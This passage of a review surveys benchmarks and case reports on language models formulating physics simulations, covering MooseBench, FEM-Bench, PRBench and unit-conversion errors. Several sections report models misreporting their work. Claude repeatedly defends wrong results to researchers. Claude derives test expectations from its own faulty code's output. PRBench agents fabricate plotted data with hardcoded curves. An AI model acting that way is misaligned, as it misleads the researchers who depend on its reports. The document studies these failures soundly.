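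The difficulty of the problems has a similar effect. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which formulation was not the main obstacle on simple school problems. This is plausible because a question about how many pens two children have is hard to misread, which leaves arithmetic as the main source of error.

### Changing one step at a time

Experiments can avoid some of these disputes by changing only the formulation or only the calculation. If more accurate arithmetic hardly raises the score, arithmetic errors weren't causing most of the failures.

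MatSciBench tested five models without extended reasoning on 1,025 text-only questions. The models answered first in prose and then with Python code that a computer ran for them. Answers within 5% of the reference counted as correct.

| Model | Without code | With code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.4% | 70.2% | +2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5% | 64.8% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0% | 68.8% | +1.8 |
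| Kimi K2 | 68.8% | 69.5% | +0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.5% | 68.4% | −0.1 |

Code reduced numerical errors in every model, but about 30% to 35% of the answers were still wrong. Ran and colleagues similarly found that results with code and prose differed by no more than about three points in atmospheric science. Exact arithmetic evidently fixes only a small share of failures on textbook problems.

One of the questions shows why. It asks how strong the steel in a spring must be if the spring has to store a given amount of energy per unit volume, U = 2.07 MPa, without permanent damage. The steel's stiffness, E, is 207 GPa. The required strength is

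σ = √(2UE) = √(2 × 2.07 × 207,000) = 926 MPa

A solver has to know this formula and convert 207 GPa to 207,000 MPa. Leaving the stiffness as 207 gives a wrong answer of about 29 MPa, and doing the arithmetic in Python would not correct the error.

Asking the models to review their own solutions lowered accuracy for four of the five. The reviews changed 342 answers from right to wrong and 233 from wrong to right. In about 70% of the answers that became wrong, the model had wrongly criticized a correct solution. Checking a solution takes much the same knowledge as writing it, so a model that lacks that knowledge can't check its own solutions reliably.

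A further experiment improved the formulation and kept the solver the same. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, separate a solution into a physical model and the calculation that follows from it. The physical model states what the question asks for, which conditions and laws apply, and which equations connect the quantities. The researchers gave 400 problems to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images as well as text:

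- With no physical model, it solved 72 problems (18.0%).
- With a physical model it had written itself, it solved 80 (20.0%).
- With one written by a stronger model, Qwen3.5-Flash, it solved 154 (38.5%).

The last result is direct evidence that poor formulation was limiting the small model's performance. The stronger model may have helped with more than choosing equations, because it could also read the diagrams more accurately and may have worked out some of the algebra. Reading diagrams is itself a serious obstacle. In MatSciBench, 69% of the errors on questions with images came from extracting the wrong information, such as a misread value on a graph. Even with the better physical model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed more than 60% of the problems, so it must also have had trouble using the equations.

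The researchers then trained four small language models to write out a physical model before calculating, and rewarded them for getting its details right. The table compares their accuracy on PhysReason, one of the five test sets, with the accuracy achieved by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with a physical model |
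|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 17.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.0% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.8% | 54.0% | 53.3% |

The three weaker models gained 2 to 6 points over ordinary training, but Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest, lost a little. On the other test sets, the change in its score ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 1.7. The method may therefore help leading models little, perhaps because they already work out the physics before they calculate.

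Separating formulation from solving can also lower accuracy. Cao and colleagues trained a model to turn stories into plain mathematical problems and passed its output to another model to solve. Qwen3-14B scored 57.7% when it solved the stories directly, 56.2% when a copy without this training formulated them first, and 24.6% when a trained copy did. A solver given only the formulation cannot recover a condition that the first model left out.

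Training a single model to do the whole task worked better. The base version of Qwen3-14B solved 39.0% of the plainly retold 2024 AIME problems after training on 50,000 ordinary mathematics problems, and 52.5% with story versions added to the training data. Adding the stories also raised its score on the original problems from 50.4% to 56.5%.

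## Simulation code that runs but describes the wrong problem

The kettle formula works because it treats all the water as having the same temperature. Many engineering problems can't be simplified this way. To calculate how heat moves through a nuclear fuel pellet or how a pollutant spreads through soil, engineers write the equations in a file and solve them numerically with a program. Writing this file is another kind of formulation, and language models increasingly do it. Mistakes in the file are easy to overlook because the program will often solve the wrong problem and still produce a convincing picture.

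The encoded problem is the set of equations, conditions and coefficients in the file. It may differ from the problem the user described.

### What a simulation file contains

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, introduced MooseBench, a benchmark of 220 requests for simulations. One request describes a substance spreading through a square region, 1 m on each side. A correct file for this request contains the following:

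- *Equation.* The concentration c changes over time by diffusion: ∂c/∂t = D ∂²c/∂x². Here x is the distance from the left edge.
- *Coefficient.* The diffusivity D, which determines how fast the substance spreads, is 0.1 m²/s.
- *Boundary conditions.* The concentration at the left edge is always zero. Through the right edge, 1 mol of the substance enters per square metre per second. Nothing crosses the top or bottom.
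- *Initial condition.* The concentration is zero everywhere at the start.
- *Time span.* The simulation covers 2 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds.

The file also divides the square into small pieces, called elements, on which the program calculates an approximate solution. This is the finite-element method.

The table shows how a single change to the file affects the exact solution. Concentrations are in mol/m³ after 2 seconds.

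| Encoded problem | Left edge | Right edge |
|---|---|---|
| As requested | 0 | 5.04 |
| No condition for the left edge | 0.61 | 5.05 |
| Initial concentration of 1 | 0 | 5.81 |
| Steady state instead of change over time | 0 | 10.00 |
| Diffusivity of 1 m²/s | 0 | 0.99 |

All five problems have a smooth solution that rises from left to right, and all the results have the dimension of a concentration. The missing condition is especially hard to notice because MOOSE, the open-source simulation program that MooseBench uses, treats an edge with no condition as sealed and gives no error message. Substance that should leave on the left accumulates there, but the concentration on the right changes by only 0.2%.

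Song and colleagues show the same effect in a rectangle with a round hole. The substance should flow around the hole without entering it. They made five versions of the file, each with one mistake: a hole that absorbs the substance, a missing source, a uniform diffusivity where it should vary by location, a steady state instead of change over time, and a wrong initial condition. MOOSE solved all five and produced a plausible concentration map for each.

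### Reading the problem from the file

MOOSE files have a structure that makes the encoded problem fairly easy to recover. Each term of the equation has its own entry, as does each boundary condition, and MOOSE adds up their contributions. Song and colleagues used this to build a checker that neither runs the simulation nor asks a language model for an opinion. It works in four steps:

1. It looks up each entry in a table that links types of entry to mathematical terms, and fills in the coefficients from the file.
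2. It does the same for a reference file written by an expert.
3. It puts both problems in a standard form, for example by combining two diffusion terms with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.06 into one with a coefficient of 0.1.
4. It compares them item by item and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million.

If the file for the square region had no condition for the left edge, the checker would report a missing boundary condition. If the file contained a type of entry that isn't in the table, the checker would mark the affected items as unresolved.

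To test the checker, the researchers altered the 220 reference files automatically. They made 962 harmless changes, such as renaming variables, reordering entries or splitting one term into two. The checker accepted all of them. A simpler program that compared the entries directly would have flagged 742. The researchers also made 1,313 changes to the physics, such as doubling a coefficient, deleting a term or reversing the sign of a reaction. The checker accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286 as violations, marked nine as unresolved and could not reconstruct an equation from the other 18.

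The researchers also ran some of the altered files in MOOSE. The solution stayed the same in all 77 harmless cases and changed in 75 of the 80 harmful cases that allowed a comparison. This is good evidence that the checker responds to the physics rather than to how a file is written. But the researchers chose the kinds of harmful change themselves, and most correspond directly to items on the checker's list. Language models may make stranger mistakes, so the 98% detection rate may not hold for files they write.

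### How often runnable files are wrong

Song and colleagues first gave the 220 requests to three models, which had to write each file in a single attempt. In November 2026 they tested a second group that included newer models. These models wrote a specification of the problem before writing the file, and a program then corrected some of their MOOSE syntax. The table shows what happened to the files that ran.

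| Model | Specification first | Files that ran | Violated the reference | Unresolved items only | Satisfied every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 145 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 112 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | no | 91 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 132 | 75 (57%) | 18 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | yes | 78 | 52 (67%) | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | yes | 110 | 73 (66%) | 8 | 29 |
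| GPT-6 Sol | yes | 143 | 97 (68%) | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | yes | 133 | 40 (30%) | 18 | 75 |

GPT-6 Sol produced more runnable files than most of the other models, but 68% of them described a different problem from the reference. For GPT-6.1 Terra, that share was 30%, but only about a third of its 220 files both ran and satisfied every check. Two small Qwen3 models produced only nine and eight runnable files.

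"Runnable" here includes files that started solving but failed later. Counting only the files that ran to completion changes the results little. Of the 348 runnable files from the first three models, 272 ran to completion, and 39% to 56% of those violated the reference, depending on the model.

Most violations were in the physics. The first three models produced 180 files that violated the reference. Of these, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition, and some had both. Only seven were wrong solely in the size of the region or the time span.

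GPT-5.4 and every model in the second group ran with extended reasoning switched off. Each model made one attempt per request, always choosing the most probable token, and could not consult MOOSE's documentation or inspect a solution before submitting the file. Extended reasoning can make an enormous difference, as it did for GPT-5's multiplication, so the 68% may greatly overstate how often GPT-6 Sol would fail with it switched on. The results are better evidence that a successful run is a poor test of whether a file describes the right problem, whichever model wrote it.

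### Do the violations matter?

A file can differ from the reference without giving a different answer. To see how often this happens, Song and colleagues ran the first three models' files for 98 of the requests and compared the solutions with the reference solutions at fixed points. They measured the relative error,

‖u − u_ref‖ / ‖u_ref‖

where u is the list of values from the model's file and u_ref the list from the reference. A solution that is zero everywhere has an error of 1, and one with every sign reversed has an error of 2.

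Of the 63 comparable files with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1%, and the median relative error was 1.93, or about twice the size of the solution. Among the 48 files that satisfied every check, six were off by more than 1%, and the median relative error was 0.00004.

The exceptions show that the checker doesn't recognise equivalent formulations or assess whether the elements are small enough. One flagged file gave the right answer by treating an elastic bar as a mathematically equivalent diffusion problem. Two of the files that passed every check had the same equations, coefficients and boundary conditions as their references, but their solutions differed from the reference solutions by about 100%. The reaction in those problems took place in a layer about 0.3 mm thick, and the elements were between 1 and 5 mm wide, so neither the model's file nor the reference could represent the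 layer properly.

The comparison also doesn't account for differences in units, so it flags a file that consistently uses millimetres where the reference uses metres. Such false alarms are probably uncommon among the 63 files, since most of those gave very different solutions. However, a file that correctly reported temperatures in Celsius instead of kelvin would also look wrong. Only 120 of the 294 files could be compared. Most of the others failed, couldn't be matched to the reference or used a different region or time span.

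Errors in the reference files can also cause false alarms. The researchers found that 34 of their reference files gave reaction terms the wrong sign, which made substances multiply when they should have decayed, or the reverse. They corrected the signs before calculating the results.

### When the checker's report makes a file worse

A list of specific mistakes should help a model repair its file. In normal use, though, there is no expert reference, so the checker must compare the file with the model's own specification of what the user wants. If the model has misread the request, the checker will report a correct file as wrong.

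Suppose a model writes a correct file for the square region, in which 1 mol per square metre per second enters on the right, but the model's specification mistakenly fixes the concentration there at 1. The checker reports the mismatch, and the model replaces the correct condition in the file with the wrong one. The new file runs as well as the old one did.

Song and colleagues measured how often this happened. They gave each model one chance to repair its file, either with the checker's report or with only an instruction to check its own work. They scored each repaired file from 0 to 1 by the share of checks it satisfied, giving more weight to serious errors. The table shows how much higher or lower the average score was with the report than with the self-check.

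| Model | Report based on the model's specification | Report based on the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.037 | +0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.018 | +0.035 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.048 | +0.018 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.024 | +0.025 |

With the models' own specifications, the report did more harm than the self-check for three of the four models. GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse after the report in 35 cases. In 28 of them, the model introduced a real violation by removing a supposed one. GPT-5.4 mini never made this mistake after the self-check, perhaps because a model changes less when it rereads its file without a definite list of errors.

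The researchers then corrected the specifications in three steps, fixing a third of the correctable errors each time. Three models had done worse with the report than with the self-check. Their results with the report improved relative to the self-check at every step, and were better than with the self-check after the last one. The starting files and the form of the report stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the wrong specifications caused the harm.

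A model's average accuracy in writing specifications doesn't predict whether the report will help it. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications of the seven models tested but was among those the report harmed most. A single wrong item in the specification can spoil a correct file. Running the file doesn't reveal the error, since more of GPT-5.4's files ran after the report (143) than after the self-check (138). The specification is much easier to read than the simulation file, so anyone using such a checker should read it before letting the model act on the report.

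### Comparing one number with a known answer

Most other tests check a simulation's output instead of the problem its code describes. The simplest way is to compare one result with a known value. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this with 15 problems for COMSOL, a commercial simulation program. The problems range from heat flow to the price of a stock option.

The best system was an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It could run its code, read the error messages, look up commands and try again. On average, 88% of the lines in its solutions ran without an error, but it produced a usable value for only two of the 15 problems. One value was within 10% of the target. The agent answered 20 °C, and the correct temperature was 18.3 °C. COMSOL's default temperature is 20 °C, so the agent had probably not calculated anything. In kelvin, the two temperatures differ by only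 0.6%, so even a 1% tolerance would have accepted the default.

Another agent attempted the same problems in Python, which models know much better. It produced usable values for 11 problems, only four of them within 10% of the target. Getting the code to run was no longer the difficulty, but without COMSOL's ready-made physics, the agent had to write all the equations itself. The models in these experiments are much weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

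Unlike reading the file, comparing the result with a target value can reveal elements that are too large or other numerical errors. But it checks only one aspect of the solution. If the target for the square region were the concentration at the right edge, a file with no condition for the left edge would produce a value that is off by 0.2% and pass.

### Conservation laws and expert assertions

Another approach is to check whether the simulated world obeys the laws of physics. *PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing programs for 200 scenes, such as a cloth falling over a sphere or raindrops landing on water, in the physics simulator Genesis. Positions and speeds were read directly from the simulator. Total momentum after a collision had to be within 5% of its original value, and a falling object's acceleration had to match gravity.

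Experts also wrote 436 assertions about the scenes without seeing any code. One assertion requires a ball's first rebound to reach 60% to 95% of the height it fell from. The table shows the percentage of assertions that each system's programs satisfied.

| System | Assertions satisfied |
|---|---|
| Experts' own programs | 98.6% |
| Trained three-part system | 70.6% |
| One fine-tuned model | 32.1% |
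| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 19.7% |

The three-part system uses a 32-billion-parameter model to write the program, correct errors when it fails to run, and adjust the physical values. Xie and colleagues trained it on 1,000 similar scenes in the same simulator, so its lead over the commercial models, all of which are now old, is partly due to that training. It kept some of its advantage in MuJoCo, a simulator it wasn't trained on. It scored 41.2 out of 100 there on a combined measure of whether the program ran and how the result looked, compared with 28.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

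A program that failed to run was counted as failing every assertion, so these scores reflect both coding errors and physics errors. The conservation checks covered only programs that ran, which separates the two kinds of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs passed 35.3% of these checks, and the three-part system's passed 81.4%. Here too, whether a program ran was a poor indicator of whether its physics was correct.

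Checking conservation laws can reveal errors in a simulation, but a simulation that passes may still describe the wrong problem. If a request specifies a ball dropped from 1 m and the program drops it from 2 m, the ball still accelerates correctly and may rebound to a normal fraction of its starting height. In the diffusion example, all the faulty files conserve the substance. Assertions can check such details, but only if the expert thought to include them, and each scene had only one to three assertions.

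Judging a simulation by how it looks is even less reliable. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on writing code for animations, using a model that accepts video to check whether the animations matched their descriptions. The best model passed 21.5% of the time. The test deliberately ignores numerical accuracy, and some descriptions are physically impossible. In one, a ball launched horizontally from a height of 1.2 m lands after 1.6 seconds. A real ball would land in about half a second, so an accurate simulation would contradict the description.

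### Writing the solver itself

MOOSE and COMSOL supply the numerical methods, so a model only needs to describe the problem. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write parts of a finite-element program themselves. Its 33 tasks are at the level of a first graduate course, such as calculating the stiffness of a beam. Each task specifies exactly what the model's function must do, and a program compares the function's output with that of a correct one on several sets of inputs.

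The researchers ran the three strongest models five times on every task.

| Model | Solved at least once | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30 of 33 | 26 of 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29 of 33 | 16 of 33 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 33 | 19 of 33 |

These scores are much better than those on MooseBench, even though the models are older than GPT-6 Sol. The detailed instructions probably help, because the model doesn't have to work out which problem the user means. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 also used their high reasoning setting.

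Every model failed the same three tasks, all of which require a formula for how a load already on a beam changes its resistance to bending. Engineers use this formula to calculate when a column will buckle. The benchmark includes three versions of the buckling calculation, with different component functions supplied. When the researchers supplied all the functions, all three models combined them correctly in every attempt. When they supplied only the function for the difficult formula, Gemini and Claude succeeded in four of five attempts and GPT-5 in two. When they supplied none, no model succeeded. The models evidently understood the overall calculation but did not know this one formula well enough to write it down.

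Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also asked models to write tests for the functions. A good test accepts a correct function and rejects faulty ones, such as a beam function that confuses bending up and down with bending sideways. GPT-5 did best, and on average 73.8% of its tests met both requirements. No model wrote an adequate test for the buckling calculation, although nearly all could write the function itself when they had the components. A model's own tests may therefore offer little protection against faulty code where the physics is difficult.

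### Recovering the physics from existing code

Engineers often inherit simulation code and need to know what it does. In *Solver to System* (November 2026), Berman, Subramanian and colleagues tested whether models can work this out from ordinary Python code, which, unlike MOOSE files, doesn't label its terms. They collected 32 short programs that simulate heat, waves and flowing fluids, then reversed a sign, added a false term or disabled a step in each to make a faulty version that still ran.

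In one experiment, eight open models received four descriptions of a system: the code, the equations, a description in words and the numerical output. They had to decide whether all four agreed and, if not, which was wrong. The models reported a disagreement in 63% of cases when the code was faulty, but also in 47% of cases when nothing was wrong, so most of the apparent detections could be false alarms. Newer Qwen models were better at identifying which description was wrong but raised just as many false alarms.

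The models also relied on names in the code. When the researchers replaced informative variable names with meaningless ones, the share of faulty descriptions that the models correctly identified fell by four percentage points. It fell by more than six points when the error was in the equations, even though the renaming left the equations unchanged.

The other experiment asked two Google models whether a program was physically valid, first after reading the code and then after running it or analysing its output. Gemini 3.7 Flash, at its high reasoning setting, was right 93% of the time from reading alone, and running the code added only 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning gained 9.3 points from running the code.

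The older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, often rejected faulty programs for the wrong reason. When it used reasoning and correctly rejected a program, 31% of its explanations missed every actual fault and 21% contained false statements about the code, as judged by another language model. Its typical mistake was to attribute strange numerical behavior to the wrong line. Gemini 3.7 Flash identified at least one real fault every time, and at its high setting only 3.2% of its explanations contained a false statement.

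That is a large improvement, but many of the faults had obvious symptoms, such as values that grew without limit or turned into error codes. The mistakes in MooseBench are harder to detect this way because the solutions look reasonable. A program that uses a diffusivity of 1 m²/s instead of 0.1 validly simulates some other substance, so a reviewer who sees only the code has no reason to object.

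## Unit and parameter errors in long simulation projects

Each file in MooseBench describes a separate simulation, so a wrong coefficient affects only one result. In a longer project, a model writes a simple simulation and then extends it over many prompts. Each version reuses the numbers from the one before, so even a low error rate becomes a problem. If a project needs 50 values, each is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all 50 will be right only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

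The most detailed accounts of unit and parameter errors are case reports, in which researchers describe what went wrong in their own projects. These reports can show how an error persists, but not how common it is. Controlled tests, which give several models the same tasks, measure success rates but rarely count unit errors separately.

### An inlet velocity four times too high

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a project to simulate a reactor that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the reactor, gas containing methane flows through a tube furnace and deposits carbon on a copper foil. A researcher with no experience of the MOOSE simulation framework or such reactors built the simulation with language models in April and May 2026. The work had six stages, starting with temperature alone and ending with the chemistry on the foil.

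At the third stage, GPT-5.4 had to set the speed at which the gas enters the tube. The flow rate was 100.5 sccm, or standard cubic centimetres per minute. Despite its name, this unit counts an amount of gas. One sccm is the amount that would fill 1 cm³ at standard conditions, usually 0 °C (273.15 K) and one atmosphere (760 Torr), flowing past every minute. The gas enters this reactor at 300 K and only 800 mTorr, so it takes up far more space:

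1. *Pressure.* 800 mTorr is 0.8 Torr, and 760 / 0.8 = 950. The gas expands 950 times, to 100.5 × 950 = 95,475 cm³ per minute.
2. *Temperature.* Warming the gas from 273.15 K to 300 K expands it by a factor of 300 / 273.15, to about 104,860 cm³ per minute.
3. *Time.* Dividing by 60 gives about 1,748 cm³ per second.
4. *Area.* The tube is one inch (2.54 cm) wide inside, so its cross-section is π × 1.27² = 5.067 cm². Dividing 1,748 by 5.067 gives 345 cm/s, or 3.45 m/s.

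The model set the gas's starting speed to 14.6 m/s. Chiang and He don't explain where this number came from, but using the furnace temperature of 1,273 K in step 2 instead of 300 K gives exactly 14.6 m/s. If that was the mistake, the unit conversions were correct and only the temperature was wrong. The later stages of the simulation calculate how the gas expands and speeds up as it heats, so starting at 14.6 m/s counts the expansion twice. The hot gas would then have an average speed of about 62 m/s instead of roughly 14.6 m/s.

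Each stage had a numerical test, but the tests could not detect this error. The third stage required the speed in the middle of the tube to be twice the inlet speed, and 29.2 m/s is twice 14.6 m/s. The fourth required the gas to speed up in proportion as its density fell, and the fifth required the simulation to conserve mass. All three tests compare one part of the simulation with another, so they pass even if every speed is four times too high. Only a comparison with a separately calculated value, such as the 3.45 m/s above, would have revealed the error.

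The error was discovered at the 16th prompt of the sixth stage. Chiang and He write that it had lasted 13 prompts, but their own counts imply more than 20, since the fourth stage alone took five. The researcher had switched to GPT-5.5 two prompts earlier, so the newer model may have helped find the error.

### Plausible explanations for wrong results

In another version of the project, Claude Opus 4.6 entered the molar mass of carbon (the mass of one mole, a fixed number of atoms) as 12 kg/mol. The correct value is 12 grams per mole, or 0.012 kg/mol, so part of the reaction calculation was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The model also made a mistake in the formula for the density of a gas,

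ρ = PM/(RT)

where P is the pressure, M the molar mass, R the gas constant and T the temperature. It used M upside down. A dimension check would catch this second mistake, because dividing by M doesn't give a density, but it would accept 12 kg/mol as a molar mass.

With the wrong density formula, graphene covered 98.5% of the available surface within half a second. Based on the published reaction rates, this should take about 100 seconds. Yet the program solved its equations without difficulty, the coverage stayed between 0 and 100%, and the simulation conserved mass almost perfectly.

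When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it three times, arguing that the reaction was slow compared with the movement of the gas. This can explain why the methane concentration hardly changed, but not why the surface filled up so quickly. Claude had already given the same explanation for two earlier revisions, which contained different errors, so the explanation was poor evidence that the new result was right.

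*spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a larger project, which began in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, and later 4.7, wrote about 12,000 lines of code to calculate slight distortions in the radiation left over from the early universe. One term in the calculation describes the light that electrons emit when ions deflect them. Claude mistakenly divided this term by the electron density, which made it about 10¹¹ times too small.

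The code passed 375 automated tests despite this error. Claude had taken the expected answers for the relevant tests from the code's own output, so the tests only confirmed that the code still gave the same results. The physicists noticed the problem when they compared the output with published work. Claude then argued that another process dominated at all times, which was wrong but consistent with the faulty output.

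Both projects show that asking a model whether its own result makes sense can delay the discovery of an error. They are case reports in which the researchers themselves judged what counted as a failure, so they don't show how often models defend wrong results.

### When a unit error looks like something else

A unit error can be hard to find even when it causes an obvious failure. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a problem from the 12th Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition (GTOC 12). Contestants plan routes for a fleet of spacecraft that mine asteroids, chosen from 60,000 candidates, and bring the material back to Earth within 15 years. The models wrote and ran code, and received feedback from the competition's official checking program on whether their routes were physically valid.

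No attempt produced a valid solution. The researchers read more than 600 rounds of debugging by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and identified inconsistent units and reference frames as the most serious and widespread source of error. A reference frame is the choice of origin and axes for describing positions and speeds. The model mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, and it often combined the problem statement's units with a software library's different default units.

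In one example, the code used a Lambert solver, which finds an orbit between two positions for a given travel time. The solver required positions in kilometres, but the code supplied them in astronomical units. One astronomical unit is the Earth's average distance from the Sun, about 149.6 million km, so reading that distance as 1 km places the Earth 1 km from the Sun's centre. The solver failed, and the model responded by widening the range of launch dates, which could not have fixed the problem. Printing the positions would have made the error fairly obvious, but the model rarely inspected intermediate values.

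Del Campo and colleagues give no count of errors by type, so "most widespread" is their judgment. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score written plans from nine models, and the average rose from 9.3 out of 26 for GPT-4 Turbo to 21.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that models understand the mission much better than they can carry it out. The scores are rough, since Gemini gave ten of o3's plans an average of 19.6 while GPT-5 gave the same plans 13.2. The close study of debugging covered only Gemini, so it can't show whether the models with better plans also handled units better.

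The researchers used the prompt to warn the model about common mistakes, including inconsistent units between libraries. They describe these warnings as extremely useful but did not measure their effect, and the warnings were not enough to produce a valid route.

### Reproducing published physics

The best controlled measurement of long projects is *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), by physicists at Peking University. It uses 30 published papers from 11 areas of physics, each with results that depend on a substantial calculation or simulation. An agent received the paper and a description of the required output, then had to write the code from scratch, run it and reproduce the paper's numbers. Experts had already reproduced every result, which showed that the tasks were possible.

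An AI marker compared each agent's work with the experts' code and data. Accurate data counted for 60% of the score, correct code for 30%, understanding the method for 5%, and delivering all the files for 5%. The table shows average percentage scores over three attempts at each task.

| Agent | Method | Code | Data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex | 78.0 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 |
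| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 72.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.9 | 22.0 | 11.4 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.2 | 19.3 | 8.9 | 18.5 |
| Minimax 2.7 | 55.6 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| GLM-5 | 50.5 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 17.9 |

Codex and OpenCode are programs that let a model edit files and run code. The last four models also used OpenCode. An attempt counted as a full success only if it scored above 90% in all four categories. No agent achieved this on any task.

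Agents most often failed by describing a formula correctly but coding it incorrectly. Agents reversed signs, left out factors or used the wrong normalisation. In one task, a missing step moved a laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds, outside the time range of the output, so the calculated intensity was practically zero. The agent had also overestimated two of the pulse's parameters by factors of 20 and 62. Many such programs ran without an error message, and the agents almost never traced a strange result back to its cause.

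Agents also mixed conventions. In a task on the forces between quarks, the original paper described particles by their mass and used k for the tension of the "string" that binds quarks together. The agent switched to a modern version of the equations, which uses a different parameter, κ. It later mistook the paper's k for κ and inserted the string tension where κ belonged.

Some agents gave up on the calculation and invented data. In one case, the agent's program appeared to simulate a material, but the plotted results came from exponential curves with constants written directly into the code. The results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

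The scores are from March 2026, and considerably stronger models have appeared since. Qiu and colleagues don't count unit errors separately, so the low data scores show only that small mistakes of many kinds ruined the final numbers.

### Mixed units in a single script

A single input file can also require many consistent choices. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, tested eight models on writing scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The models were released between August 2024 and April 2026. Each wrote ten scripts for each of three requests, 240 in total.

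| Request | Correct syntax | Ran | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring an aluminium crystal to room temperature and pressure | 76 of 80 | 67 of 80 | 58 of 80 |
| Heat a nickel crystal from 300 K to 2,500 K | 69 of 80 | 57 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 km/s | 48 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 1 of 80 |

Scripts counted as running if they completed ten steps. Some did so only after the researchers replaced a faulty description of the forces between atoms with a dummy. The last column is less certain for the three newer models because only a program checked their results, while experts checked those of the five older models by hand.

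The impact request was the hardest partly because it mixed units. It gave some distances in nanometres and others as multiples of the spacing between atoms in the crystal, but the script needed ångströms (1 Å = 10⁻¹⁰ m). The script also needed speeds in ångströms per picosecond (1 Å/ps = 100 m/s), and the correct speed was 20 Å/ps.

Models frequently entered the projectile's speed of 2 km/s as 2000, apparently because they converted it to m/s. LAMMPS reads this as 200 km/s, a hundred times too fast, which makes the projectile's kinetic energy 10,000 times too high. Holbrook and colleagues don't report exactly how many scripts contained this error. They found that failures on this request came mainly from mistakes in describing the forces and in laying out the projectile and target.

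Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then each wrote one script for each of the three requests, with access to a tool that checks the syntax, runs the script for ten steps and returns any errors. The tool comes with a guide to common mistakes. Five of the six scripts were fully correct, which is encouraging because none of Opus 4.7's ten earlier scripts for the impact request had been correct. But six scripts are too few to measure an improvement. The models also made few repairs after using the tool, so the guide or the different working environment may have helped more than the checks.

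The sixth script passed every automatic check even though its simulated region was 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times too large in volume. Sonnet had multiplied the dimensions by the spacing between niobium atoms, about 3.3 Å, one extra time. An expert found the error by reviewing the script.

### Converting each value exactly once

A double conversion is especially likely when two parts of a system can each do the conversion. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) reports this problem in automating the collection of results from dark matter searches. These results are curves showing how strongly a hypothetical particle could interact with ordinary matter without having been detected in experiments. This strength is called the coupling. Some papers plot the coupling g, while others plot g² or another related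 quantity, and the collection needs one standard form.

Suppose that g is 10⁻⁸ and a paper plots g², which is 10⁻¹⁶. Recovering g requires taking the square root exactly once. If the language model leaves this to the conversion program, but the program is written for input that is already converted, the collection records 10⁻¹⁶, which is eight orders of magnitude too small. If both take the root, it records 10⁻⁴, which is four orders too large. In the real system, missing and repeated conversions turned correct readings into errors of about eight orders of magnitude.

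The researchers let only the conversion program convert values. The model now has to return the numbers exactly as plotted and state which quantity they represent. With this rule, the result for one paper previously affected by the problem differed from the reference by 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 10%.

A model may still convert the numbers without being asked, so the program also checks whether they are plausible for the stated quantity. If the label says g² but the values are in the normal range for g, the program doesn't take the square root again. This avoided an error of six orders of magnitude in one case. Another check rejects a curve if it differs by more than a factor of 100 from values in the paper's text. It rejected 26 curves in a test on 329 papers, but Yuan and Ramanathan don't report how many of the 26 were correct. Such wide limits can catch a missing power of ten in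 a prefix, but they would not have caught an inlet velocity that was four times too high.

These examples came from a fixed sequence of steps, in which models read the papers and ordinary code did the conversions. The researchers have since tested an agent that does its own conversions and can run code, inspect the figures and revise its answer. The table shows how often each system's curve covered nearly the same range as the reference and was within a factor of two of it at at least 90% of the compared points.

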